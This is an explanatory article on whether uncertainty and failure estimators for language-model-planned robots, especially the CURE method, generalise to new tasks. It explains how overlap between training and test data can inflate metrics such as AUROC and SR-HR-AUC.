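# Do robot uncertainty estimators work on new tasks? Overlapping training data and how to test for it

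## What do familiarity and clarity scores tell a robot, and when does their training overlap with the test?

Robots that follow plain-language instructions usually run on at least two learned models. A planner, which is a large language model, turns the instruction into steps. A policy turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements; one common kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model. Both produce an output even when their training gives them no basis for it. Some researchers therefore add an uncertainty estimator, a model that outputs a number for how likely the robot is to be wrong, so that the robot can stop or ask a person first. Developers train these estimators on a fixed collection of tasks and often test them on similar tasks, so the published figures may not hold for other kinds of tasks.

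### One request, from instruction to decision

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an estimator named CURE with the example of a kitchen robot at a counter that holds a Coke, a Sprite and an apple. A user tells the robot, "give me something to drink".

The planner receives the instruction and a list of the objects, and produces a plan to hand over the Coke. Before the robot moves, a second, smaller language model processes the instruction, the list and the plan. Its internal activations at the end of that text form a vector that represents the task. Small networks turn the vector into scores, and a formula combines the scores into one uncertainty value. The robot fetches the Coke if the value is low, and stops or asks which drink the user wants if it is high.

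A robot can also do this without a separately trained estimator. In the method of Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, the planner writes four candidate plans, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the language model's own probability for each option serves as the score. Every option above a threshold stays in play. Their example is a request to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic and a metal bowl stand on the counter. The two plans score 0.44 and 0.41, the threshold is 0.21, both survive, and the robot asks which bowl. (The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which bounds the error rate provided that new cases resemble the past ones behind the threshold.)

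In a real office kitchen, Ren and colleagues' robot arrived at a correct plan in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, object that the method assumes the robot's policy can execute any plan it is given. Their own robot can act, ask a question, or request that a person step in and correct its movement. A robot that cannot grip a can needs the correction, while one that only lacks the user's preference needs to ask "Coke or Sprite?" A single overall uncertainty score doesn't show which kind of help the robot needs, which is a good reason to estimate uncertainty about the user's preference separately from uncertainty about the robot's ability.

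### Three estimates and the data behind them

A familiarity score measures how closely a task resembles the tasks the estimator trained on. Computing it requires only a list of those training tasks, not their outcomes. CURE uses random network distillation (RND), from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Engineers create one network with random weights and never change it, then train a second network to reproduce its outputs on known tasks only. The second network's error is the score, and it should be larger on unfamiliar tasks. The 2018 paper tested this on images of handwritten digits and found that the more examples of a digit the training set contained, the smaller the error on new images of that digit. The paper also notes that a powerful enough training procedure might make the second network match the random one on every input, in which case the error would no longer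 distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

A clarity score estimates whether an instruction determines what the user wants. Training one requires instructions labelled clear or ambiguous. For *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset for kitchen robots, a language model wrote clear tasks and then reworded each one as little as possible to make it ambiguous. The label has to depend on the scene as well as the sentence. *SG-CoT* (2026) points out that "Pick up the cup" becomes ambiguous when there are several cups, or none.

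Whether an instruction counts as ambiguous also depends on the labeller's convention. Yin and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous when more than one object or destination fits it, so the request for a drink is ambiguous. Ren and colleagues treat "Bring me a cola" as a request that either Coke or Pepsi satisfies, so picking either one is correct. An estimator trained under one convention would look poor when tested under the other, even with the same robot.

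Prompting can replace training here. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a language model to rate the request from 0 (exactly one correct solution) to 1 (critical details missing), and to report its confidence in its next action separately. Someone still has to choose the rating above which the agent must ask for clarification.

The chance of success takes the most work to train because it requires rollouts, which are recorded attempts labeled as successes or failures. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure predictor that uses a VLA's internal features to update its score while the arm is moving. For the real-robot test, its developers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 rollouts in all. They had to label only the final outcome of each rollout, not the moment it went wrong. CURE instead estimates success before the robot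 moves, and Yin and colleagues train that estimate only on tasks with clear instructions.

Familiarity is much easier to estimate than the chance of success. *SAFE* argues against substituting one for the other, because a general-purpose policy will often meet tasks outside the known set and succeed at some of them. A robot can also fail at a familiar task, such as by dropping a wet can of Coke after fetching Coke a thousand times.

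### Lack of knowledge and plain chance

Researchers sort uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to pick up a toy car from under a table when it can't see the car. The robot can reduce this uncertainty by moving and looking. Intrinsic uncertainty, which many papers call aleatoric, comes from chance in the world, such as where people will step as the robot carries a glass to another room. The usual test, set out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), is whether more information could reduce the uncertainty. Neither label is absolute, according to the same paper, because changing the model or context can turn one kind into the other.

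Yin and colleagues classify familiarity and clarity as epistemic uncertainty and the expected success rate as intrinsic uncertainty. The success rate doesn't fit its category well, because a number learned from past outcomes mixes both kinds. If a can slips one time in twenty, that is more or less chance. But a policy that has never learned to open a drawer will fail at drawers every time, and that failure is epistemic by the usual test because training would fix it. Clarity is also hard to classify. Sun and colleagues separate ambiguity from uncertainty because ambiguity starts in the user's words, and they complain that the field defines all these terms in contradictory ways.

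*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance never shrinks with more data from the same source and disappears only with data from a different one. In a kitchen, for example, ten thousand more requests for drinks would make an estimator's scores more accurate for drinks but probably do very little for its scores on wiping up milk.

### New to which model?

The estimator has its own training set, separate from the planner's and the policy's, so calling a task "unseen" is ambiguous unless we specify which of the three hasn't seen it. A planner trained on much of the internet has seen Coke, drawers and recycling bins in many combinations, while the estimator that grades its plans may have trained on only a few hundred kitchen requests.

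*SAFE* shows how much the training tasks of a policy and its failure predictor can differ. In its simulated tests on LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks, the developers withheld three of ten tasks from the failure predictor but used policies that other teams had already fine-tuned on LIBERO. The withheld tasks were therefore new to the predictor but familiar to the policy. The real-arm tests were nearly the reverse, because the developers trained the predictor on rollouts from ten of their 13 tasks but collected no demonstrations of any of them for the policy. The policy may well have met similar tasks, though, in the large general dataset it was trained on. When a household robot gets a very odd request, the task is new to both the policy and the predictor, and we can only assume that results from either arrangement apply.

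### How test data can overlap with training data

Overlap is any sharing of tasks, wording, objects, scenes or starting states between the data that built an estimator and the data that test it. It comes in degrees, here from the closest to the easiest to miss:

- The same starting state. Two rollouts begin with the Coke, the Sprite and the apple in identical positions and the arm in the same pose. One goes into training, the other into the test, and only chance during the attempt separates them.
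- The same instruction. "Give me something to drink" occurs on both sides, but the cans stand elsewhere on the counter.
- The same template with other objects. The estimator trains on "put the Coke in the drawer" and the test has "put the Pepsi in the drawer".
- The same scene. The test request is different in kind, say "throw away the apple", but the counter, the drawers and the bins are the ones from training.
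- Tuning on the test domain. Training and test share no rollout at all, but the developers chose a threshold or a weight by checking which value worked best in the test kitchen. Yin and colleagues, for instance, searched for two of CURE's weights in the kitchen environment on which they also report results.

Several of these usually occur together, often by design. Ren and colleagues build kitchen scenarios from 18 objects and seven types of instruction, and sample 400 of these scenarios to set the threshold. Their guarantee covers new scenarios from the same pool, so for their purpose the test cases have to resemble the calibration cases. Readers go wrong when they apply a figure from such a pool to kitchens in general.

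### Three ways to grade the score

Suppose a robot tries ten times to fetch drinks without help and fails four times. The table below uses invented data and lists the attempts from highest to lowest risk score. The last column gives the success rate if a person takes over that attempt and every riskier one, and always succeeds.

| Risk score | Outcome without help | Help rate | Success rate with help |
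|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | failure | 10% | 70% |
| 0.90 | failure | 20% | 80% |
| 0.80 | success | 30% | 80% |
| 0.70 | failure | 40% | 90% |
| 0.60 | success | 50% | 90% |
| 0.50 | success | 60% | 90% |
| 0.40 | failure | 70% | 100% |
| 0.30 | success | 80% | 100% |
| 0.20 | success | 90% | 100% |
| 0.10 | success | 100% | 100% |

AUROC is the chance that a random failure has a higher risk score than a random success; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. If the failure that scored 0.40 had scored 0.85, the AUROC would be 0.96, so ten rollouts give only a rough estimate. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.83, but a robot that asks for help when the score is above 0.5 would then never ask.

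Rank correlation compares two orderings, here risk and failure, and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Yin and colleagues use Spearman's version, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks. That formula assumes no ties, but when ten attempts have only two possible outcomes, nearly all of them are tied on outcome. The formula gives 0.62 for the table, while the correct calculation, an ordinary correlation in which tied cases share their average rank, gives 0.57. Because of the ties, even a perfect ordering of these attempts would reach only 0.85. The measure suits tasks that a robot has tried many times, because their success rates spread out between 0 and 1.

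The curve of success rate against help rate is the easiest to read. It rises from 60% with no help to 100% with help on every attempt. Random scores would give a straight line with an area of 0.80 under it, and perfect scores would give a curve that reaches 100% at a help rate of 40%, with an area of 0.92. The table's curve has an area of 0.88. Yin and colleagues rescale the area so that random is 0 and perfect is 1, which gives 0.08/0.12, or 0.67. When every attempt either succeeds or fails and no scores tie, this number equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives the same information as the AUROC.

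A low help rate is not good in itself. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) notes that a robot should ask whenever the request is ambiguous, and it counts two errors separately: asking when the task is clear (overasking) and being certain but wrong (overstepping). It also describes a robot that is asked for soda and offers a choice of Coke, Sprite or apple. The usual measures record no fault, because the robot asked for help and the right answer was on the list.

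These numbers describe only the attempts used to calculate them. If the ten attempts came from the estimator's home kitchen, with requests like those in its training data, an AUROC of 0.83 is still useful to an owner who mostly wants drinks, because handing over two attempts in ten halves the failures. But that AUROC isn't evidence about wiping up milk, because none of the attempts involved wiping. A claim about new tasks needs test cases like the 100 novel scenes and instructions that Liang and colleagues collected alongside their ordinary test set of 200.

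## What did the test of the CURE estimator show, and what did it leave untested?

CURE, the estimator behind the drinks example, combines a familiarity score, a clarity score and an expected success rate into one uncertainty value. Yin and colleagues tested it on two sets of robot tasks, where it ranked plans by risk better than every existing method they tried. They also write that CURE lacks generalisability and needs fitting to each set of tasks. They report no test on tasks deliberately kept out of training, so the size of that weakness is unknown.

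### How CURE scores a plan

The second language model in the drinks example, Llama3.2-8B, turns the instruction, scene and plan into a vector. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. CURE uses the last layer's list for the last fragment as the task vector, T. Yin and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only small networks that take T as input.

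The paper's kitchen prompts describe a scene as a list of objects, such as Coca-Cola, Sprite and apple. A vector computed from such a list doesn't encode where the cans are or whether one is wet. Two attempts with the same request, objects and plan would get the same score, even if the can is out of reach in one of them.

The familiarity part uses random network distillation (RND). Let f be the fixed random network and g the one that learns to copy it. For a set D of known tasks, training minimises the average squared distance between the two outputs:

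L = (1/|D|) Σ ‖f(T) − g(T)‖²

For a new task, CURE computes the distance without squaring it, A_sim = ‖f(T) − g(T)‖. If each network produced only two numbers, and their outputs differed by 0.003 on one and 0.004 on the other, A_sim would be 0.005. Although "sim" stands for similarity, a larger value means a less familiar task.

Another small network takes T and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1: A_amb, which should be near 1 when the instruction is ambiguous, and p, the expected success rate. Each training example has labels for whether the instruction is ambiguous and whether the robot carried out the planned steps successfully. The loss is cross-entropy, −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 2.30 when q is 0.1.

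The loss leaves out the success penalty for ambiguous instructions, although CURE uses p for every request. For "give me something to drink", CURE can only extrapolate p from clear requests. Here p is perhaps best read as the robot's chance of handing over a Coke if the user wanted a Coke.

Yin and colleagues also offer a slower clarity check that needs no training. They give a language model a list of the objects and possible destinations, and prompt it to choose all those that fit the request. A_amb is 0 if the model picks one object and one destination, and 1 if it picks more. The prompt is tailored to one particular kitchen, but it lists a single garbage can where the test kitchen has separate bins for landfill, recycling and compost, so the check can't detect ambiguity about which bin the user means.

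### The formula at work

CURE combines the three scores as follows:

U = 1 − a₁(1 − a₂·A_amb)·p + a₃·A_sim

The weights are a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 30. Suppose the request for a drink has an ambiguity score of 0.9, an expected success rate p of 0.9 and the same distance as above, 0.005. The bracket is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.46, and multiplying it by p gives 0.414. The familiarity term is 30 × 0.005, or 0.15, so U is 1 − 0.414 + 0.15, or about 0.74. The table compares this with other requests, again with invented scores.

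| Request | A_amb | p | A_sim | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me something to drink" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| "Bring me the Coke" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| "Wipe up the milk", if RND finds it unfamiliar | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.030 | 1.05 |
| "Wipe up the milk", if RND finds it familiar | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.30 |

The two wiping rows show how much U depends on the familiarity term, A_sim, when a task is new. Suppose the robot has never wiped anything, and the success estimate is wrongly high because the network learned from fetching and sorting. Then only A_sim can raise U. If A_sim stays small, the robot treats wiping as no riskier than fetching a Coke.

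U can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability of failure, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated it against actual success rates. The distance also has no natural unit. Its size depends on the two networks and on how long the second one trained, so a weight of 30 that suits one trained pair may be far too large or too small for another.

### Two borrowed sets of tasks

Both test environments come from Ren and colleagues, who named their own method KnowNo. In the kitchen, a mobile robot stands at a counter beside the three bins. Each scenario has three objects on the counter, and the instruction is equally likely to be any of seven types:

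- a plain request with one right answer, such as "Bring me a Coke";
- an indirect request with one right answer, such as a healthy fruit to munch on, which means the apple;
- a plain request with several acceptable answers, such as a cola when there is both Coke and Pepsi;
- an indirect request with several acceptable answers, such as "something with a kick", which either Red Bull or jalapeño chips would satisfy;
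- a request that leaves the place open, such as "Put the Coke in the drawer" when there are two drawers;
- a request that could end in an unsafe action, such as putting a bowl on the stove;
- a request with an unclear pronoun, such as asking the robot to dispose of "it" when a sponge and a bag of rice chips are on the counter, and only the mention of cleaning shows which one the user means.

The tabletop environment simulates an arm moving three blocks and three bowls. Each instruction fills a template with a verb, a number or colour, an object, a position and a reference object. The options allow at most 1,800 combinations, some of them nonsensical. Ren and colleagues then make the wording vaguer with substitutes from fixed lists. A block becomes a "cube" or a "thing", two blocks become "a few", and "to the left of" becomes "near" or "beside". An estimator could do well on these instructions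 by learning which words signal vagueness, without learning more generally what makes a request ambiguous.

Some of these tasks don't fit CURE's definition of ambiguity. In two of the seven types of kitchen task, any suitable object counts as a success, yet CURE's clarity score would make the robot more likely to ask. This may be one reason a weight of 0.6 on ambiguity worked better than a higher one.

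In other tasks Ren and colleagues draw the user's real goal at random. When the user says "the drawer", the top and bottom drawers are equally likely to be the right one, and no estimator can predict which. If 50 of 100 tasks were clear and always succeeded, and the other 50 succeeded half the time because the robot had to guess between two drawers, an estimator that perfectly separated the clear tasks from the ambiguous ones would still score only about 0.67 on the scale used for CURE, where 1 is perfect. CURE's scores should be read with this kind of limit in mind.

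It is also unclear what counts as success in CURE's kitchen test. Yin and colleagues report running all experiments on a computing server and describe no physical robot, so success presumably means that the plan matched the user's goal. If so, the test would miss failures in carrying out a correct plan, such as dropping a can. The tabletop test at least took place in a physics simulator.

### How much better were the scores?

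The main measure is the rescaled area under the curve of success rate (SR) against help rate (HR), which Yin and colleagues call SR-HR-AUC:

SR-HR-AUC = (actual area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

They also report Spearman's rank correlation, and say the goal is a high correlation between success and *uncertainty*. Taken literally, that would reward an estimator for assigning high uncertainty to plans that work. Their positive figures make sense if they correlated success with confidence instead.

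The comparison included KnowNo, IntroPlan, which retrieves stored knowledge before estimating uncertainty, and six ways of getting a confidence value from a language model. The table gives the main results. A dash marks a method that Yin and colleagues didn't run on the tabletop.

| Method | Kitchen, Spearman | Kitchen, SR-HR-AUC | Tabletop, Spearman | Tabletop, SR-HR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.293 |
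| KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| Clarity prompt alone | 0.433 | 0.371 | – | – |
| CURE without familiarity | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.732 |
| CURE with the clarity prompt added | 0.466 | 0.547 | – | – |

CURE beat KnowNo in both environments, 0.534 to 0.395 in the kitchen and 0.732 to 0.351 on the tabletop. If every test case is a single success or failure and no scores tie, these figures correspond to AUROCs of 0.77 for CURE and 0.70 for KnowNo in the kitchen, and 0.87 and 0.68 on the tabletop.

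The rescaling makes the gaps look larger than their practical effect. It divides by the area between the random and perfect curves, which is y(1 − y)/2, where y is the success rate without help. This area is at most 0.125. If CURE and KnowNo start from the same success rate, CURE's kitchen lead of 0.139 amounts to at most 1.7 percentage points of success, averaged over all help rates, and its tabletop lead to at most 4.8 points. The benefit can be larger at a particular help rate, and a robot's owner would care mostly about the rate they use.

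KnowNo was at a disadvantage in this test because it produces a set of plausible plans and has no single uncertainty value. Yin and colleagues instead used the language model's probability for its top option, which depends heavily on the model. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it favoured options D and E over A and B, and the robot needed more help as a result. Their main results used Google's PaLM-2L, whereas Yin and colleagues ran their planners on open Llama models.

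A more basic difference is that CURE's network learned from labelled successes and failures, while KnowNo's score comes straight from a language model that had no such training. Some of CURE's lead may come simply from having labelled examples. Comparing CURE with even a very simple predictor trained on the same vector and labels would show how much CURE's particular design contributes, but Yin and colleagues report no such comparison.

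Recognising ambiguity probably accounts for much of the kitchen result. The clarity prompt alone had a slightly higher rank correlation than CURE's trained network without familiarity, although its SR-HR-AUC was lower. Adding the prompt to KnowNo raised KnowNo's SR-HR-AUC from 0.395 to 0.501, about three quarters of the way to CURE. But the appendix formula for this combination also includes p, the trained success estimate, so the prompt may not account for the whole gain. The paper also describes the prompt-only method inconsistently, as a yes-or-no score in the main text and as a formula containing p and A_sim in the appendix.

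### What did familiarity add?

Yin and colleagues ran CURE with and without the familiarity term. The term raised SR-HR-AUC from 0.483 to 0.534 in the kitchen and from 0.703 to 0.732 on the tabletop. The tabletop gain is less than a tenth of CURE's total lead over KnowNo there. By the calculation above, the term raises the success rate, averaged over all help rates, by at most 0.6 points in the kitchen and 0.4 on the tabletop.

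Gains of this size could partly be due to chance. The paper doesn't state the number of test cases, but the reported p-values are consistent with about 300 in each environment. With 300 cases split evenly between successes and failures, the standard error of a single SR-HR-AUC value is around 0.05. The error of a difference between two versions tested on the same cases should be smaller, but Yin and colleagues don't report it. Their p-values test whether each method does better than no correlation, which is much easier than beating the version without familiarity. They repeated two versions of CURE 11 times in the kitchen and found little variation between runs. This is good evidence that the method is stable on those tasks, but it doesn't show how the result would change with a different sample of tasks.

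The choice of weights also makes the kitchen figure harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues tuned the weights in the kitchen environment, first trying values of a₂ from 0.1 to 0.9 with a₃ fixed at 30, then values of a₃ from 0 to 3,000 with a₂ fixed at 0.6. They kept the values that gave the best results there and mention no separate tuning set. If they searched on the same cases that they report, the best value of a₃ would do at least as well as no familiarity term, because the range includes 0, which switches the term off.

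The tabletop result is better evidence because the paper gives a single setting of the weights and describes no search on the tabletop. Familiarity helped there even with weights chosen elsewhere. The gain was only 0.029, but it suggests that the kitchen gain wasn't purely a product of tuning.

Even so, both gains come from ranking ordinary test cases. A familiarity score could improve the ranking slightly because some objects or phrasings were rarer in training than others. In a household robot, its main use would be to flag kinds of requests that were absent from training, such as wiping up milk when the robot has only fetched and sorted. Yin and colleagues did not identify any group of requests as new in this sense in either experiment.

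### Where did the training tasks come from?

Yin and colleagues say they used code or a language model to build the training data for the clarity and success network. For the RND network, they mention only a dataset of "known tasks". They don't say how many training tasks there were, which objects and templates they used, or how they kept training tasks separate from test tasks.

They are clearer about the test data, stating in the checklist required by the NeurIPS conference that the evaluation datasets are identical to KnowNo's. They answered yes to a checklist question about whether the paper specifies training and test details such as data splits. They pointed to their descriptions of the model, hyperparameters, datasets and baselines, but none of these explains a split.

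These statements are consistent with anything from heavy to very little overlap between the training and test sets. If the code filled in Ren and colleagues' templates, the training set could contain instructions that match the test set word for word. A language model might instead have written quite different requests, with other objects and phrasings. The paper doesn't specify which happened, so it would be wrong to report overlap as a fact or to treat the results as performance on unseen tasks.

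The released materials may be enough to check for overlap. Yin and colleagues state that their supplementary material includes the code and datasets for all three estimates, and the conference version, under the slightly different title *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, links to a code repository. Anyone with the datasets could compare the training and test tasks, looking first for identical instructions, then for shared templates, and then for shared objects. If many tasks match, they could remove the matching training tasks, retrain the small networks and see how far the scores fall. Retraining would take fairly little compute because the language model stays frozen.

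### What the developers say about new tasks

Yin and colleagues' results support their central claim that, in these two environments, CURE's estimates follow actual success more closely than those of existing methods. They also acknowledge the main weakness, that CURE needs training on existing data, lacks generalisability and requires "deployment tailored to specific task sets". They don't claim that the kitchen figure applies to household robots in general.

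The CURE paper makes a few broader claims with less support. It describes CURE as independent of any particular planner, and CURE does attach to a planner without changing it. But its success estimate is trained on the outcomes of one planner's plans. A better planner would succeed at tasks where the old one failed, so the estimate would probably need new labels. The experiments used one planner per environment and didn't test switching planners. The paper also suggests that CURE could work outside robotics, but doesn't test this.

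The most important claim for safety is that CURE gives high uncertainty in unseen environments. Yin and colleagues say that this keeps the robot safe, although new training is needed to restore accuracy. If they are right, CURE's failure is fairly harmless, because a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would ask for help too often. But they also admit that CURE lacks generalisability, and a network that generalises badly can be confidently wrong, which is worse. They report no experiment that shows which of the two happens.

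A new environment is also only one kind of novelty. A robot that has worked in the same kitchen for a year may be asked for the first time to wipe up milk, with the usual counter and objects around it. The text that CURE processes would look mostly familiar, and the paper doesn't show whether one unusual verb would increase the distance enough to matter.

The paper's measures couldn't have settled the question anyway, because SR-HR-AUC and Spearman's correlation, like AUROC, depend only on the order of the scores. Neither would change if every score in a new kitchen rose or fell by 0.5. To check the claim, Yin and colleagues would have had to compare the scores themselves between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They could have made a first attempt with the tasks they already had, by training CURE on the kitchen tasks alone, applying it to the tabletop, and reporting how far U rose and how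 often the robot's plans failed there.

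## Why can an estimator look better than it is when training and test tasks resemble each other?

An estimator can do well in a test by learning facts that hold only for the tasks in that test. It may have learned which tasks the robot usually fails, which sentences came with which label, or how attempts from particular starting positions ended. Its developers may also have chosen settings that happen to suit the test data.

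### Knowing only which task it is

Suppose the kitchen robot tries two tasks ten times each. It succeeds nine times at fetching a Coke but only once at opening a drawer. An estimator based only on which task the robot is doing gives every Coke attempt a risk score of 0.1 and every drawer attempt 0.9. A Coke attempt scores 0.1 whether the robot has a firm grip on the can or is knocking it over.

The 20 attempts contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs. A tie earns half credit in the AUROC.

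| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Coke | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Coke | Drawer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coke | Coke | 1 × 9 = 9 | ½ | 4.5 |
| Drawer | Drawer | 9 × 1 = 9 | ½ | 4.5 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC, which compares attempts from all the tasks together, is 0.90. The within-task AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each task separately. Here every pair inside a task is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. If two equally frequent tasks have success rates of p and 1 − p, with p above one half, this kind of score has a pooled AUROC of p² + p(1 − p), which equals p.

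Now the user asks the robot to wipe up milk for the first time. The estimator has learned one number for fetching and one for opening drawers, but none for wiping. If it gives every wiping attempt the same score, its AUROC on wiping is 0.50, whatever the score is. The score also isn't based on how often the robot actually fails at wiping. It might be near 0.1 because the request resembles fetching, or near 0.9 because it resembles opening drawers.

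Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the same example with real data. A coding agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten, so a score that used only the task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.900 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. They split the pooled figure into two parts:

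A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same task, and A_cross is the AUROC over the other pairs. In the kitchen example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82. With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. In one of their datasets, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, it is about 0.0007. Going from guessing to perfect on the same-task pairs would then raise a monitor's pooled AUROC by less than 0.001.

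In their largest dataset, about 80,000 runs, one score used no information from the current run, only how often the agent's other attempts at the same task had failed. It reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run reached only 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks.

Many robot failure predictors use the policy's internal activations, so it matters what information such activations contain. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of two language models partway through coding tasks. The classifiers identified the code repository almost perfectly, but predicted success within a task barely better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar pattern on maths problems after rebuilding a published predictor that uses a model's activations at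 the start of its answer. After four tokens (words or word fragments), the predictor had an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem.

These agents work with text, and a robot arm may give clearer signs of trouble. Even for text agents, the evidence suggests that there is a weak early signal, and on some datasets it grew stronger later in the run. The arithmetic still applies to robots, though. Bulut also points out that a test with one attempt per problem has no same-problem pairs, so its AUROC can't show whether a predictor has learned anything about individual attempts.

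CURE gives the same score to every attempt with the same request, objects and plan, so its within-task AUROC on such attempts is 0.50. That is acceptable for a score that the robot computes before it moves, but CURE's results therefore measure only how well it ranks different requests.

Some knowledge of difficulty carries over to new tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model that used only properties of the tasks and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on coding tasks outside its training data. Their own version, which used the task's text and the name of the code repository, reached only about 0.6. The estimator with two stored numbers is an extreme case, and a real one will probably fall between memorising failure rates and learning what makes a task hard.

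### Filling the same template twice

Researchers often produce instructions by filling in a template. In the tabletop tasks that Yin and colleagues used, a typical instruction is to move the green block to the left of the blue bowl. A simplified version with six objects to move, five other objects to place them beside, and four relations (left, right, in front and behind) would have 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 instructions.

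Suppose the developers draw 400 training instructions at random, with repeats allowed and every instruction equally likely. One draw misses a given instruction with probability 119/120. All 400 draws miss it with probability

(119/120)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.035

So a random test instruction has about a 96% chance of appearing word for word in the training data. In a test of 300 instructions, only about 11 would be new. An estimator that memorised the right clarity label for every training instruction and flipped a coin for the new ones would be correct about 98% of the time.

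This calculation is an illustration, not a count of any paper's data. The real tabletop template is larger, with 1,800 possible combinations. If all were equally likely, 400 training draws would cover about 20% of test instructions word for word.

Removing exact repeats would help less than expected, because near-repeats would remain. Suppose "move the green block to the left of the blue bowl" never occurred in the 400 draws from the small template. The chance that training included the same block and bowl with another relation is still above 99.99%. The estimator would have been trained on every word of the new sentence and on a nearly identical sentence.

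How much a repeated instruction helps an estimator predict the label depends on the estimator's other inputs. If it also uses camera images, two attempts with the same instruction can look quite different. CURE receives only text, so if the list of blocks and bowls is always the same, a repeated instruction with the same plan produces exactly the same vector as in training. The clarity network can then reproduce a label it has already learned, and the familiarity score is low because training lowered it for that vector. Such a test could show that CURE handles its training instructions well, but it would contain almost nothing unfamiliar for the familiarity score to detect.

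Even failure predictors that follow the robot's movements can depend on wording. *ActProbe* (2026) describes one that combines the policy's actions with an embedding of the instruction, a vector that represents its meaning. When given an embedding from a related task instead of the correct one, the predictor still beat one from *SAFE* in four of five task categories. With an embedding from an unrelated task, it generally did worse than with no language at all. The predictor wasn't simply memorising sentences, because related wording also worked. However, its score did depend on the instruction, and it's not obvious how that would affect its performance on a request unlike any in training.

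### Starting from the same positions

Within-task AUROC gives an estimator no credit for telling tasks apart, but memorising outcomes within a task can still inflate it. Suppose the robot fetches a Coke from 20 stored starting positions, always failing from eight and always succeeding from the other twelve. An estimator that memorised those outcomes would have a within-task AUROC of 1 if the test reused the positions. On new positions it would have 0.50, unless it had also learned why some positions are difficult.

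Simulators make this kind of overlap easy to create by accident, because they store starting states so that researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, describe a study with such overlap and explain clearly what it means. They ran OpenVLA, an open VLA model with seven billion parameters, on five simulated LIBERO tasks, 20 times each, with clean camera images and with various changes to them. The model succeeded in 57 of 100 rollouts with clean images and in 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image.

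At every step they recorded the model's internal activations, then fitted a logistic regression probe to pick out the steps shortly before a failure. The AUROC in this study therefore compares individual steps rather than whole rollouts. It is the chance that a step in the last 15 or so before a failure scores higher than a step from outside that window, with both steps taken from failed rollouts.

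On rollouts with the black rectangle, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler score, based on the average difference in activations between failed and successful rollouts, reached 0.654. A measure of how much the robot's actions changed when the image shifted slightly reached 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

The rollouts for fitting and testing came from separate runs, but both used the same tasks, starting states and random seed. The image changes also depended only on the seed, task, rollout number and time step. A test rollout could therefore be nearly a copy of a training rollout. Mahato and Ren note that keeping each rollout entirely on one side of the split doesn't solve this, because a second run can recreate the same rollout. They conclude that the results show "retrospective separability rather than prediction on independent episodes".

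The probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 when it was applied, without refitting, to rollouts in which the camera image jittered. The simpler score hardly changed, from 0.654 to 0.635, so the probe lost most of its advantage when jitter replaced the black rectangle. This suggests that much of what the probe had learned was specific to the rollouts it was fitted on. However, the jitter test reused the same tasks, starting states and seed, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of reusing them. Measuring that would require the same test with new starting states, which the study doesn't include.

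In a third condition, the colours changed and the policy never failed in 100 rollouts, so there were no failures to detect. This is odd, because the policy failed 43 times with clean images.

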